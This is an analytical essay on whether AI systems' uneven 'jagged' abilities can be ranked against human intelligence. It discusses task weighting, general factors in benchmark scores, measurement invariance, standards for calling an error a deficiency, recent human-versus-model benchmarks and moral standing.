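Suppose a person scores 70 on both counting and a second task, while a machine scores 30 on counting and 90 on the second task. The person's weighted average is 70 whatever the weights. The machine's is 90 − 60w, where w is the weight of counting, so the machine is ahead if counting gets less than a third of the weight and behind if it gets more. Further testing can't settle which is more intelligent, because people who already agree on the scores can still disagree about the weights.

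Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on what the tester counts as one task. If both players score the same on each half of a task as they did on the whole, splitting the picture task into counting objects and reading signs lowers the machine's average to 60. Splitting proofs into algebra and geometry instead raises it to 75. The person averages 70 either way, so the ranking reverses even though neither player's abilities have changed.

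By contrast, a machine with scores of 75, 80 and 70 would be at least as good as the person on every task and better on two, so no choice of weights could put it behind. Such clear cases are uncommon among systems with very different strengths. If two systems are equally likely to be ahead on each of ten unrelated tasks, the chance that one of them leads on all ten is 1 in 512.

It would also be absurd to rank one system above another only when it does at least as well at every task. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so we could never say that a person is more intelligent than a calculator. In practice, people rule out silly ways of weighting different abilities without agreeing on the right one. The decathlon points table is a convention, and a different table might swap the gold and silver medallists, but any sensible table would put both far ahead of someone who can only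 throw the discus. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reason this way when they grant that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

Their argument therefore counts against precise scores and rankings of close rivals with opposite strengths, but rough rankings can still hold. Two people who give counting weights of 0.4 and 0.6 will both rank the person in the example above the machine.

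### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems". A savant system exceeds normal adults in at least one ability and falls short of them in others. Many people define AGI as AI that behaves indistinguishably from a normal human on ordinary mental tasks. Schneider points out that to meet this definition, developers would have to make chatbots worse at some things as well as better at others. If we don't expect a machine to surpass us until one acts just like us, we may be surprised.

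"Savant syndrome" describes people who have a cognitive or developmental disability and an extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date over several decades. Many autistic people find the concept deeply problematic, partly because others have stereotyped them as savants. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to say that such people have an unfamiliar pattern of skills and deficits, and they describe AI the same way.

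They call typical human intelligence "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence". An intelligence is more familiar the more it is like us. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either because it isn't an animal that has to find food and a mate. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do in tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it uses the same mental mechanisms. The network that adds by rotating around circles is outwardly familiar when it gives the right sum, but inwardly very strange. "Us" also needs defining, since a hunter-gatherer and a professor will find different minds familiar.

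We can't judge how intelligent a system is from how different it is from us. A broken calculator that gives random answers is also unlike us. A system's use of a strange method also doesn't guarantee that people will remain better at some tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect us to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from AI's, but a working calculator's architecture differs from ours too, and we aren't better than it at any sums.

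They conclude that a bizarre failure on one task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. They also conclude that a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system has broad abilities like a person's.

Both conclusions are right about proof, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel go too far when they write that sceptics can't justifiably use such a failure as evidence. If general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, each goal that a system reliably fails to achieve slightly narrows the range of goals it can achieve, so even a single failure provides some evidence, though it is weak.

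They also suspect that critics who make much of single errors tacitly rely on the linear model. If intelligence had only one dimension, they say, one egregious mistake would show that a system was nowhere near our level. That doesn't follow, because chess ratings put all players on one scale, and a grandmaster who overlooks a simple checkmate is still a grandmaster. The critics must also assume that whatever is easy for people is easy for anything at the human level. So someone can believe in a single scale and still refuse to draw large conclusions when a system miscounts the objects in a picture.

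### Common factors in AI scores

The weights matter only because a system can be good at one task and bad at another. If every system that was better at proofs was also better at counting, every sensible set of weights would produce the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a reason not to expect this, which is that skills correlate poorly across animal species and, to some extent, within a species. Researchers have now measured how skills correlate in language models.

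Researchers give each model a set of tests, as psychologists do with people. They then use a statistical procedure to find the one number per model that accounts for as much of the difference in scores as possible, and they report the share it accounts for as "variance explained". With five unrelated tests, the best single number would explain about 20%. It would explain 100% if all five tests put the models in the same order with the same spacing. In people, this number is called the general factor, and it usually explains 40 to 60%.

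Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed early models such as GPT-3. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-duplicates. More recent analyses appear in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The percentage for Ilić and Gignac also comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

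| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors (33%, 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% by one factor, or 77% without the trend over time |

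The percentages can't be compared directly, because the tests differ in number and variety, and similar tests produce a stronger factor. Still, the scores are clearly positively correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, all 28 correlations between eight benchmarks are positive, and they average 0.82. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between different mental tests in people at about 0.45 to 0.50.

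Burnell and colleagues are the exception, concluding that models have three separable abilities, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. If training can raise one ability while lowering another, a single score won't show both changes. But their evidence is weak, because they had almost as many tests as models and their three-factor description fitted the data rather badly. The three abilities were also positively correlated, so a general factor may underlie them.

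A general factor may also weaken over time. On the five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one factor explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among those from the following six months. The paper's explanation is that companies had started to specialise. But with only seven models in each period, the drop could easily be an accident of which models were included. Models were also approaching full marks on some benchmarks, and when every model scores around 95%, the remaining differences are largely noise.

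The same paper subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that what remains is negatively correlated for seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks. It takes this as a sign that models trade one ability off against another. But the subtraction alone would produce negative correlations, because a model can then be above its own average on some benchmarks only by being below it on others. With five benchmarks that contribute about equally to the general factor, the remaining correlations must average roughly −0.25 whether or not there are any trade-offs, and the average in the paper is −0.24.

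Language models' scores support the linear model more than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's animal examples would suggest. If one model beats another at competition mathematics, it will probably beat it at programming too, so the exact weights won't often change which of the two ranks higher. This also limits their warning against generalising from one test, because a single good benchmark is some evidence of how a model will compare with others on similar benchmarks.

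### Why the factor doesn't place models among people

A common factor describes how models differ from each other, and it can be perfect even if every model has a very jagged profile. Take three models and the person from the earlier example:

| | Proofs | Translation | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Model B | 75 | 75 | 15 |
| Model C | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Person | 70 | 70 | 70 |

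Each model scores 15 points higher than the previous one on every task, so a single factor explains 100% of the variance among the models. C clearly ranks above B, and B above A. Model A also ranks below the person, who is better at every task. But whether B or C ranks above the person depends entirely on how much weight counting is given, and calculating the factor doesn't change that.

A general factor does not imply a high level of ability. Gignac and Szodorai propose that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) should refer to the shared variance in AI systems' scores, by analogy with general intelligence in people, which psychologists find at every level of ability. On this proposal, a set of very weak models could show AGI, as long as the models that did slightly better on one task also did slightly better on the others. That is a reasonable use of the term, but people who ask whether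 AGI has arrived usually mean something else.

The general factor among models may also have different causes from the one among people. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a stand-in for a model's size, meaning its number of adjustable values. Bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything, and no comparable law holds for people. In the same way, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed would all go together in a group of children aged four to fourteen, because all three increase with age. A researcher who didn't know the children's ages might mistake the effect of age for a general ability.

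When Kearns built a statistical model that accounts for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. The statistical model also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that relies on overall trends. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had higher general scores, though the gains diminished with size. They compare this with evidence linking denser nerve cells to higher intelligence in people. If size makes a model better at everything, the factor is real, but that would give us no reason to think a model's general score measures the same thing as a person's.

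Time has a similar effect to size. Newer models are better at almost everything because their makers set out to improve on the old ones. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, release dates account for 47% to 72% of the variance on individual benchmarks. Removing this trend lowers the general factor's share only from 90% to 77%, so time can't be the whole explanation. But models also learn from overlapping text, which could make the scores of models from the same period rise together. Companies' efforts to raise scores on well-known benchmarks could have the same effect, whereas people don't usually spend months preparing for an intelligence test.

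### When the same score means the same thing

To place people and models on one scale, a tester needs what psychologists call measurement invariance. A test has it if two candidates with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know a candidate's ability, the expected score should be the same whether the candidate is a person or a model. Wechsler's verbal problems failed this condition for deaf people, who got lower scores than hearing people of the same intelligence.

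Suppose people's scores on a puzzle test follow the rule 20 + 10 × ability. Models' scores follow the rule 50 + 10 × ability, because the models have seen many similar puzzles in training. If a person and a model both score 70, the person's ability is 5 and the model's is 2.

Analyzing either group alone would not reveal the problem, because in both groups each extra unit of ability adds ten points to the score. Psychologists therefore check in turn that the same tests cluster together in both groups, that the same increase in ability raises each test's score equally in both, and that candidates of equal ability get the same average score whichever group they belong to. The puzzle test meets the first two requirements but fails the third, so we could use it to compare people with people or models with models, but not people with models.

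None of the analyses in the table of factors includes people, so none can show whether AI benchmarks are invariant between people and models. One way to check is to take people and models with the same total score and compare their results on each question. If a person and a model both get 80 questions out of 100 right, but the person's mistakes are in logic and the model's are in counting, the two totals don't measure the same ability. The reversed order of difficulty on Humanity's First Exam suggests that the totals measure different abilities, but it isn't a proper check because people and models answered different sets of questions.

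Matching candidates by their total scores can mislead if most of the questions favour models, because the totals will favour models too and the fair questions will look biased against them. The tester needs at least a few questions that are known to work the same way for both groups, and there is no agreed list of them. Without such questions, the totals don't show whether a model has more or less intelligence than a person.

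### Uneven success at research tasks

AI's performance at real work is uneven too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines how far coding agents can take over the work of the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and deliver their answers to users.

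*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports in its headline that the agents stumble on "core software engineering". An engineer might also find it easier to notice that a training run has gone wrong than to write reliable code for serving a model. The published rates have no human baseline, so they do not show whether the agents' abilities are jagged or some tasks are simply harder. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the agents with people on the same two kinds of task.

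The two rates also show how a purpose can determine the weights. If a team gave agents only these two kinds of task, and 90% of them were monitoring, about 74% of its tasks would succeed. If only 10% were monitoring, about 30% would succeed. A team can weight the tasks by its own workload, without deciding how much each kind should count toward intelligence in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is therefore much less of a problem for someone who wants to know which system is better for a particular job.

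By the same arithmetic, if the second team raised its share of monitoring from 10% to 40%, its overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents didn't improve. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so its figures over time don't isolate changes in ability.

### Measuring the tasks

OpenAI also sorted tasks by how long it estimated that a person would need for them. This puts people and machines on a common scale of a different kind, because it grades the task instead of the candidate. EconoTimes gives these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

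| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In both months, agents did worse on the tasks that would take a person longer. Here, tasks that were more demanding for people were also more demanding for machines, the opposite of the pattern on Humanity's First Exam. Human time is only a rough guide to difficulty, however. Watching a training run for three hours may take much less thought than three hours of programming. A picture of four coffee mugs takes a person a second or two, so by this measure it should be among the easiest tasks.

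Other researchers label tasks by the kind of ability they require. Before their factor analysis, Burnell and colleagues had a cognitive scientist label each of the 27 tests with the main human ability it required. Scores generally correlated most strongly between tests with the same label, so the human categories applied to the models to some extent. However, the two tests of deductive reasoning were only weakly connected to the factor that the researchers named "reasoning".

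The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has proposed measuring a single system's generality by how its successes are spread over tasks of increasing difficulty, without comparing the system with a population. Suppose ten tasks are numbered from easiest to hardest. A person solves tasks 1 to 6, while a machine solves 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 10. Both solve six, but the person is more general because they solve every task up to a certain difficulty, while the machine's successes are scattered.

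The result depends on whose difficulty we use to order the tasks. If we renumber them by how hard they are for machines of this kind, the machine's six successes become tasks 1 to 6, the person's are scattered, and the machine counts as the general one. The measure can therefore favour either side unless difficulty is defined by a property of the task itself, such as the number of moves in a puzzle or objects in a picture.

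Scales of that sort let a tester say that one solver, human or model, is reliable up to a hundred moves and another up to a thousand. Each scale measures only one demand, so a tester who wants to combine moves, objects and all the other demands into a single grade for intelligence has to choose weights again.

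## When a difference counts as a deficiency

We can call a particular error a fault without grading intelligence overall. A driver who runs a red light has done something wrong, even if nobody can rank all drivers from worst to best. Similarly, to call an AI system's behavior a fault, we need a standard that applies to that system.

Here, a difference is any divergence between a machine and people in behaviour or process, and a deficiency is a failure to meet a standard that applies to the machine. Either can occur without the other. The network that adds by rotating around circles works differently from people, but its sums are right. A model that answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem gives the same answer as many people and is still wrong. The parity argument can therefore show only that people have the same deficiency, not that the machine's failure isn't one.

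### Four standards

Critics who call a failure a deficiency could have any of these standards in mind:

| Standard | A deficiency | A difference that is not a deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Counting five mugs when there are four | Counting them correctly by a method no person uses |
| The job the system has | Writing good code for a feature nobody wanted | Writing the right code in an order no programmer would choose |
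| Consistency across equivalent cases | Changing a verdict because the options come in another order | Sticking to a verdict that few people share |
| Human likeness | Any divergence from what people do | None |

The correct count doesn't depend on who is counting. If a picture contains four mugs, a person or model that answers "five" shows a deficiency by this standard. It needn't be a deficiency in intelligence, since the cause may be poor vision.

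The standard of the job depends on what someone wants the system to do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes one way this can happen in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), where he writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but if he is right, Astra is deficient as an assistant, no matter how strange or brilliant its mathematics is.

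Two cases are equivalent if they differ only in ways that don't affect the correct answer, as when one version of a word problem adds that some of the kiwis are small. If a system gives incompatible answers to two equivalent cases, at least one answer is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which. Testers can therefore check consistency without an answer key. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. It also doesn't apply to every task, since someone who asks twice for a bedtime story probably wants two different stories.

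Human likeness is the only one of the four standards that makes every difference a deficiency. Under it, a machine is deficient even when it avoids mistakes that humans make. This standard applies when a model's purpose is to behave like people. For example, a company might want a model to predict how customers will react to a product, and a psychologist might try out an experiment on a model before recruiting people. A model that is wiser than the people it stands in for is worse for these purposes. In other cases, demanding human likeness without a reason is anthropocentric bias.

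### Judgements without a correct answer

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of human and machine judgements so far, measures how similar they are. It compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments from 100 published papers about everyday reasoning. The models got the same instructions, material and answer options as the people. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves for a bad outcome, or how much one would pay someone to do a task.

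For each experiment, the researchers compared people's average answer to each question with the model's average over ten runs. They measured the match by R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of averages. R² is 1 if the two sets have an exact linear relationship and 0 if they have none. To estimate how high R² could reasonably go, the researchers also split the human participants into random halves and compared the halves, correcting for the smaller groups.

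| Material | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The human figures describe how well one group's average predicts another's. A single person's answers would usually match the average less closely than the ceiling of 0.93. R² can also make a model look more human than it is. If people's average blame ratings for three culprits are 20, 40 and 60, and a model's are 50, 60 and 70, R² is 1 even though the model blames every culprit more. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of answers, and again the models matched people less closely than groups of people matched each other.

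Poor data doesn't explain the gap. The researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose average results matched the original averages with an R² of 0.84. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an R² of 0.62 on the same experiments.

The models judge differently from people, but on questions about blame or fair pay, that difference doesn't by itself show a deficiency. A model that blames the careless driver more than the drunk one may have bad values, but that criticism relies on a moral standard, which the participants' average answer doesn't provide.

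Wu and colleagues argue against the idea that models differ from people because they are better, using the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The more accurate Gemini was relative to people, the more closely its answers matched theirs (r = 0.72), so on these experiments its differences from people tended to go with errors. But an accurate model will automatically agree with people where most of them are right, so the correlation is little evidence about questions of blame.

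Gemini was least like people on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. Questions about what will happen to a moving object usually have a correct answer, so part of this gap may be a deficiency. R² can't show how much, because people's physical intuitions are sometimes wrong too.

The models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, got much better at mathematics, science and programming tests without becoming much more like people. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because training works best where a program can check the answer, and a program can't check judgments about blame.

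### Errors and confidence

A model can also behave like people on average but make quite different mistakes. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 standard psychological tasks and compared the results with published data on people.

In one task, the participant sees a series of letters and says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which appeared recently but not two places earlier. People and models both said "match" more often to lures than to other non-matching letters, but the models also wrongly said "match" to 33% of the non-matching letters that weren't lures, compared with 7% for people. A researcher who checked only for the lure effect would miss this difference and call the models human-like. Poor memory can't explain the models' errors, because the earlier letters were still in their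 input.

Another task is to name a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different one. When word and colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, and the models' fell from 93% to 56%. In 38% of the conflicting cases, the models answered with the word they were supposed to ignore. This weakness had mostly disappeared in the nine largest models that answer without reasoning first, but they still made far too many false matches in the letter task.

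Some differences seem to favour the models. People who study a list of related words often falsely remember another related word that wasn't on it. Without a warning, people accepted 77% of these related words and the models 45%. However, 33 of the 54 models couldn't reliably tell studied words from unstudied ones. The other 21 falsely recognised related words about 40 percentage points more often than unrelated ones, close to the 46-point gap in people. A clearer advantage appeared in a task that requires pressing a button for one colour and holding back for others. None of the nine large models ever pressed wrongly. People did so 21% of the time, but unlike the models, they had to respond quickly.

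Hou and colleagues also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 71% of the time for people and 57% of the time for the models. If confidence carried no information about correctness, the figure would be 50%. The models were also less accurate than people and, on average, more confident.

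This is a deficiency by the standard of the job, since someone who relies on an adviser needs to know which answers to check. But although the models' stated confidence was poor, the probabilities they assigned to the two possible answers were a usable signal. The right answer had the higher probability 76% of the time, slightly better than people, in the 41 models where the researchers could measure this on enough questions, and 71% of the time in the 48 models that met looser criteria. The models' performance therefore fell short of their competence. Developers might fix that by training models to state confidence that matches these probabilities, but until then a user who sees only the stated confidence is no better off.

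No people took the text versions of the study's tasks, so some of the differences may come from adapting the tasks to text. The models were also fairly small, with at most 141 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### Research taste

A disagreement is harder to classify when a question probably has better and worse answers but nobody can check them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Each of the 92 items is a pair of proposals, and the choice scored as correct is the one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

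With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from chance. All the other leading models scored within that range, though Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

Whether this is a deficiency depends on how far the researchers' preferences can be trusted. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by having them discuss the proposals in pairs, keeping only the judgements they were strongly confident about, and dropping pairs of proposals with close scores. The researchers who supplied the comparison figure had been in separate discussions, so they didn't simply persuade each other. They may have noticed real merits, or they may share the tastes of a small field. Nobody has carried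 out the proposals to see which ones work.

In comments on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected to the conclusion that models do worse than human researchers. One of the paper's authors granted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, which the models did not have. Another reader estimated that people had spent about ten minutes per proposal and doubted that either side had enough time to form a considered opinion.

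Two of the models' faults would be faults even if the researchers were wrong. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, models changed the probability they gave to each by up to 25 percentage points. Order has no bearing on quality, so this is a deficiency by the standard of consistency. The models also had trouble following instructions. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss, and the instructions said not to focus on how well it did so. Models read these instructions too, but when both proposals answered the same question, that question appeared to drive 42% of their choices. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

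Fable 5's results show how much this can matter. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Since it agreed on 60% of all 92 pairs, it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18. A judge who couldn't tell good proposals from bad would agree with the researchers about half the time. Agreeing much less often than that suggests that Fable 5 was applying a criterion of its own, though 18 pairs is a small sample.

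Agreeing with researchers only 60% of the time is too low for a model meant to stand in for a researcher's feedback, because its purpose is to match their judgments. For someone who wants good research, agreement matters only as a guide to results, and they should check the results directly where they can.

Models' taste can also be tested on their own ideas. Six models with access only to literature up to 2025 wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares these with the papers that people published the following year. A low match alone would show only a difference, since a community can overlook good ideas. But experts also reviewed AI proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. They rated the AI proposals lower, especially on how likely they were to succeed, and gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared.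 This suggests that the unusual ideas are weaker and not just neglected. However, the experts were forecasting success, and they may have found familiar ideas more convincing. Carrying out some of the unusual proposals would be a better test.

### Whether two systems make the same mistakes

Two students who both score 80% on an exam may have missed the same questions or different ones. Error consistency measures how much such mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied it to people and image-recognition networks in 2020.

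Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They will therefore agree, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, on 68% by chance. The usual measure, kappa, is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

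If they agree on 70% of the questions, kappa is 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.06. If they agree on 82%, it is 0.14 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.44. In terms of the 20 errors that each of them makes:

| Agreement | Errors in common | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 4 | 0 |
| 70% | 5 | 0.06 |
| 82% | 11 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 20 | 1 |

An agreement of 70% means only one more shared error than chance would produce. Geirhos and colleagues found that different networks made many of the same errors, as did different people, but networks and people shared barely more errors than expected by chance. In 2021 they reported that networks trained on far more images often made errors more like people's, though a substantial gap remained.

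Low error consistency is evidence against an argument for parity based on similar scores, because two systems can fail equally often without failing in comparable ways. But it is a deficiency only if the standard is likeness to humans, since the person and the model above are equally accurate whatever the value of kappa.

A low kappa is even an advantage when a person and a model check the same work. If they check 100 insurance claims, each with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors, they will both be wrong on only four. With a kappa of 0.44, they will both be wrong on 11, and comparing their answers won't reveal the mistakes they share. If models tend to share errors, a second model is a worse check on the first than an equally accurate person.

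### Mitchell's argument from jaggedness

Mitchell's main complaint doesn't depend on human likeness, although she often describes the errors as unhumanlike. In The Yale Review, she writes that AI systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't". They can write an accurate summary of one book and an equally confident summary of another that doesn't exist. Her case comes to this:

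1. A model's successes are a poor guide to where it will fail, even on questions that look equivalent.
2. People decide what to trust a system with by looking at what it has done well.
3. So people can't tell what they can safely trust the model with, which is a real shortcoming whatever kind of mind the model has.

Suppose two assistants are both right 95% of the time, but one makes mistakes only with dates and the other makes them anywhere. An employer can check just the dates in the first assistant's work, but has to check everything the second one does. This makes the second assistant much worse for the job.

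A good record can also mislead when a system relies on a pattern that may not hold elsewhere. Mitchell describes a network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It relied partly on whether there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to one. At a hospital that uses rulers in every photograph, or in none, the network could do much worse than it did in testing.

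The best reply is that errors can follow a pattern even when we can't predict them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of altered photographs that fool a network. They read experiments by Ilyas and colleagues as showing that the network is "responding consistently to features invisible to human observers". They compare this with flight, which evolved separately in different animals and works differently in each, so it fails under different conditions. Someone who understood the features a network responds to could predict its errors. On this view, some of the unpredictability comes from our ignorance, and study could reduce it. Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam nearly always recurred, so a user could learn at least some of them, as the employer learned about the dates.

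This is a good answer to the charge that the errors are bizarre, but it doesn't excuse every inconsistency. A model may predictably favour whichever proposal comes first, but its verdicts still contradict each other when the order changes. The answer also doesn't help people who have to use a system before anyone has worked out its pattern of errors. For them, the unpredictability is a deficiency, even if it later turns out to have a simple explanation.

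Mitchell's other charge is that models generalise poorly, but newer evidence has weakened this claim. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 test this ability directly. When the benchmark launched, the best of the leading systems, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the trade publication R&D World. After Mitchell's essay appeared in June 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the harness that preserves its reasoning, and used about half as many moves per level as the typical person. Systems of this kind can therefore master at least some unfamiliar problems. But a game responds to every move and has a definite goal, while an employer's request may leave the goal unclear. Hong's results and Mowshowitz's complaint concern that sort of work, so success at games doesn't answer them.

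Mitchell also describes some scholars' view that language models are a cultural technology, like the printing press or the library, rather than individual minds. On this view, human likeness is the wrong standard, since a library isn't deficient for lacking curiosity or a body. The other standards still apply, just as a library catalogue is deficient if it lists books that don't exist.

### Evidence for another form of intelligence

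Failures alone can't show that a system's intelligence is different rather than deficient. Someone who gets every chess move wrong might be following a strange strategy or might not know the rules. Anyone who claims that another form of intelligence is behind a system's errors first needs to show that the system succeeds on new problems in ways that memory and luck can't explain.

The defender should also identify a method that accounts for the failures as well as the successes, because the claim that a system thinks differently can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how. For example, when the network that adds on a 12-hour clock was given 9 + 5, the strongest alternatives to the right answer, 2, were 12 and 4. If its calculation were slightly inaccurate, it would therefore tend to miss by two hours, whereas a person who miscounts is more likely to miss by one. Errors of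 two hours would be evidence that the network was adding in its own way, while errors spread evenly over the clock would suggest that it wasn't adding at all.

To show that a failure is only a difference, someone defending the AI has to check it against every standard that applies. An unusual opinion about blame may pass, since it isn't necessarily incorrect, inconsistent or bad for the job. Saying that two visible letters match when they don't is incorrect, however the AI reached its answer. The defender can still argue that poor vision or a badly worded task caused the error, rather than a lack of intelligence, but has to test that explanation.

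### Moral standing

A being has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake, so that we can wrong it and not just its owner. People sometimes treat intelligence as relevant to moral standing, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that strange intelligence makes this connection harder to judge.

If intelligence or the capacity to reason matters morally in itself, a system could have moral standing even if its intelligence isn't humanlike. Its failure to count coffee mugs would not be a good reason to dismiss its interests, if it has any. Anyone who looked only for humanlike abilities might miss such a system.

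But intelligence may matter only because it usually comes with something else, such as sentience (the capacity for experiences like pleasure and pain) or membership in a moral community. We may reasonably treat clever behaviour in familiar animals as a sign that they can suffer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that this correlation might be absent in a strange intelligence. A system could then prove theorems that no person can, and still not be someone we could harm. They conclude that we have more reason to take the intelligence of unfamiliar systems seriously, but less reason to assume we know what it implies about how to treat them.
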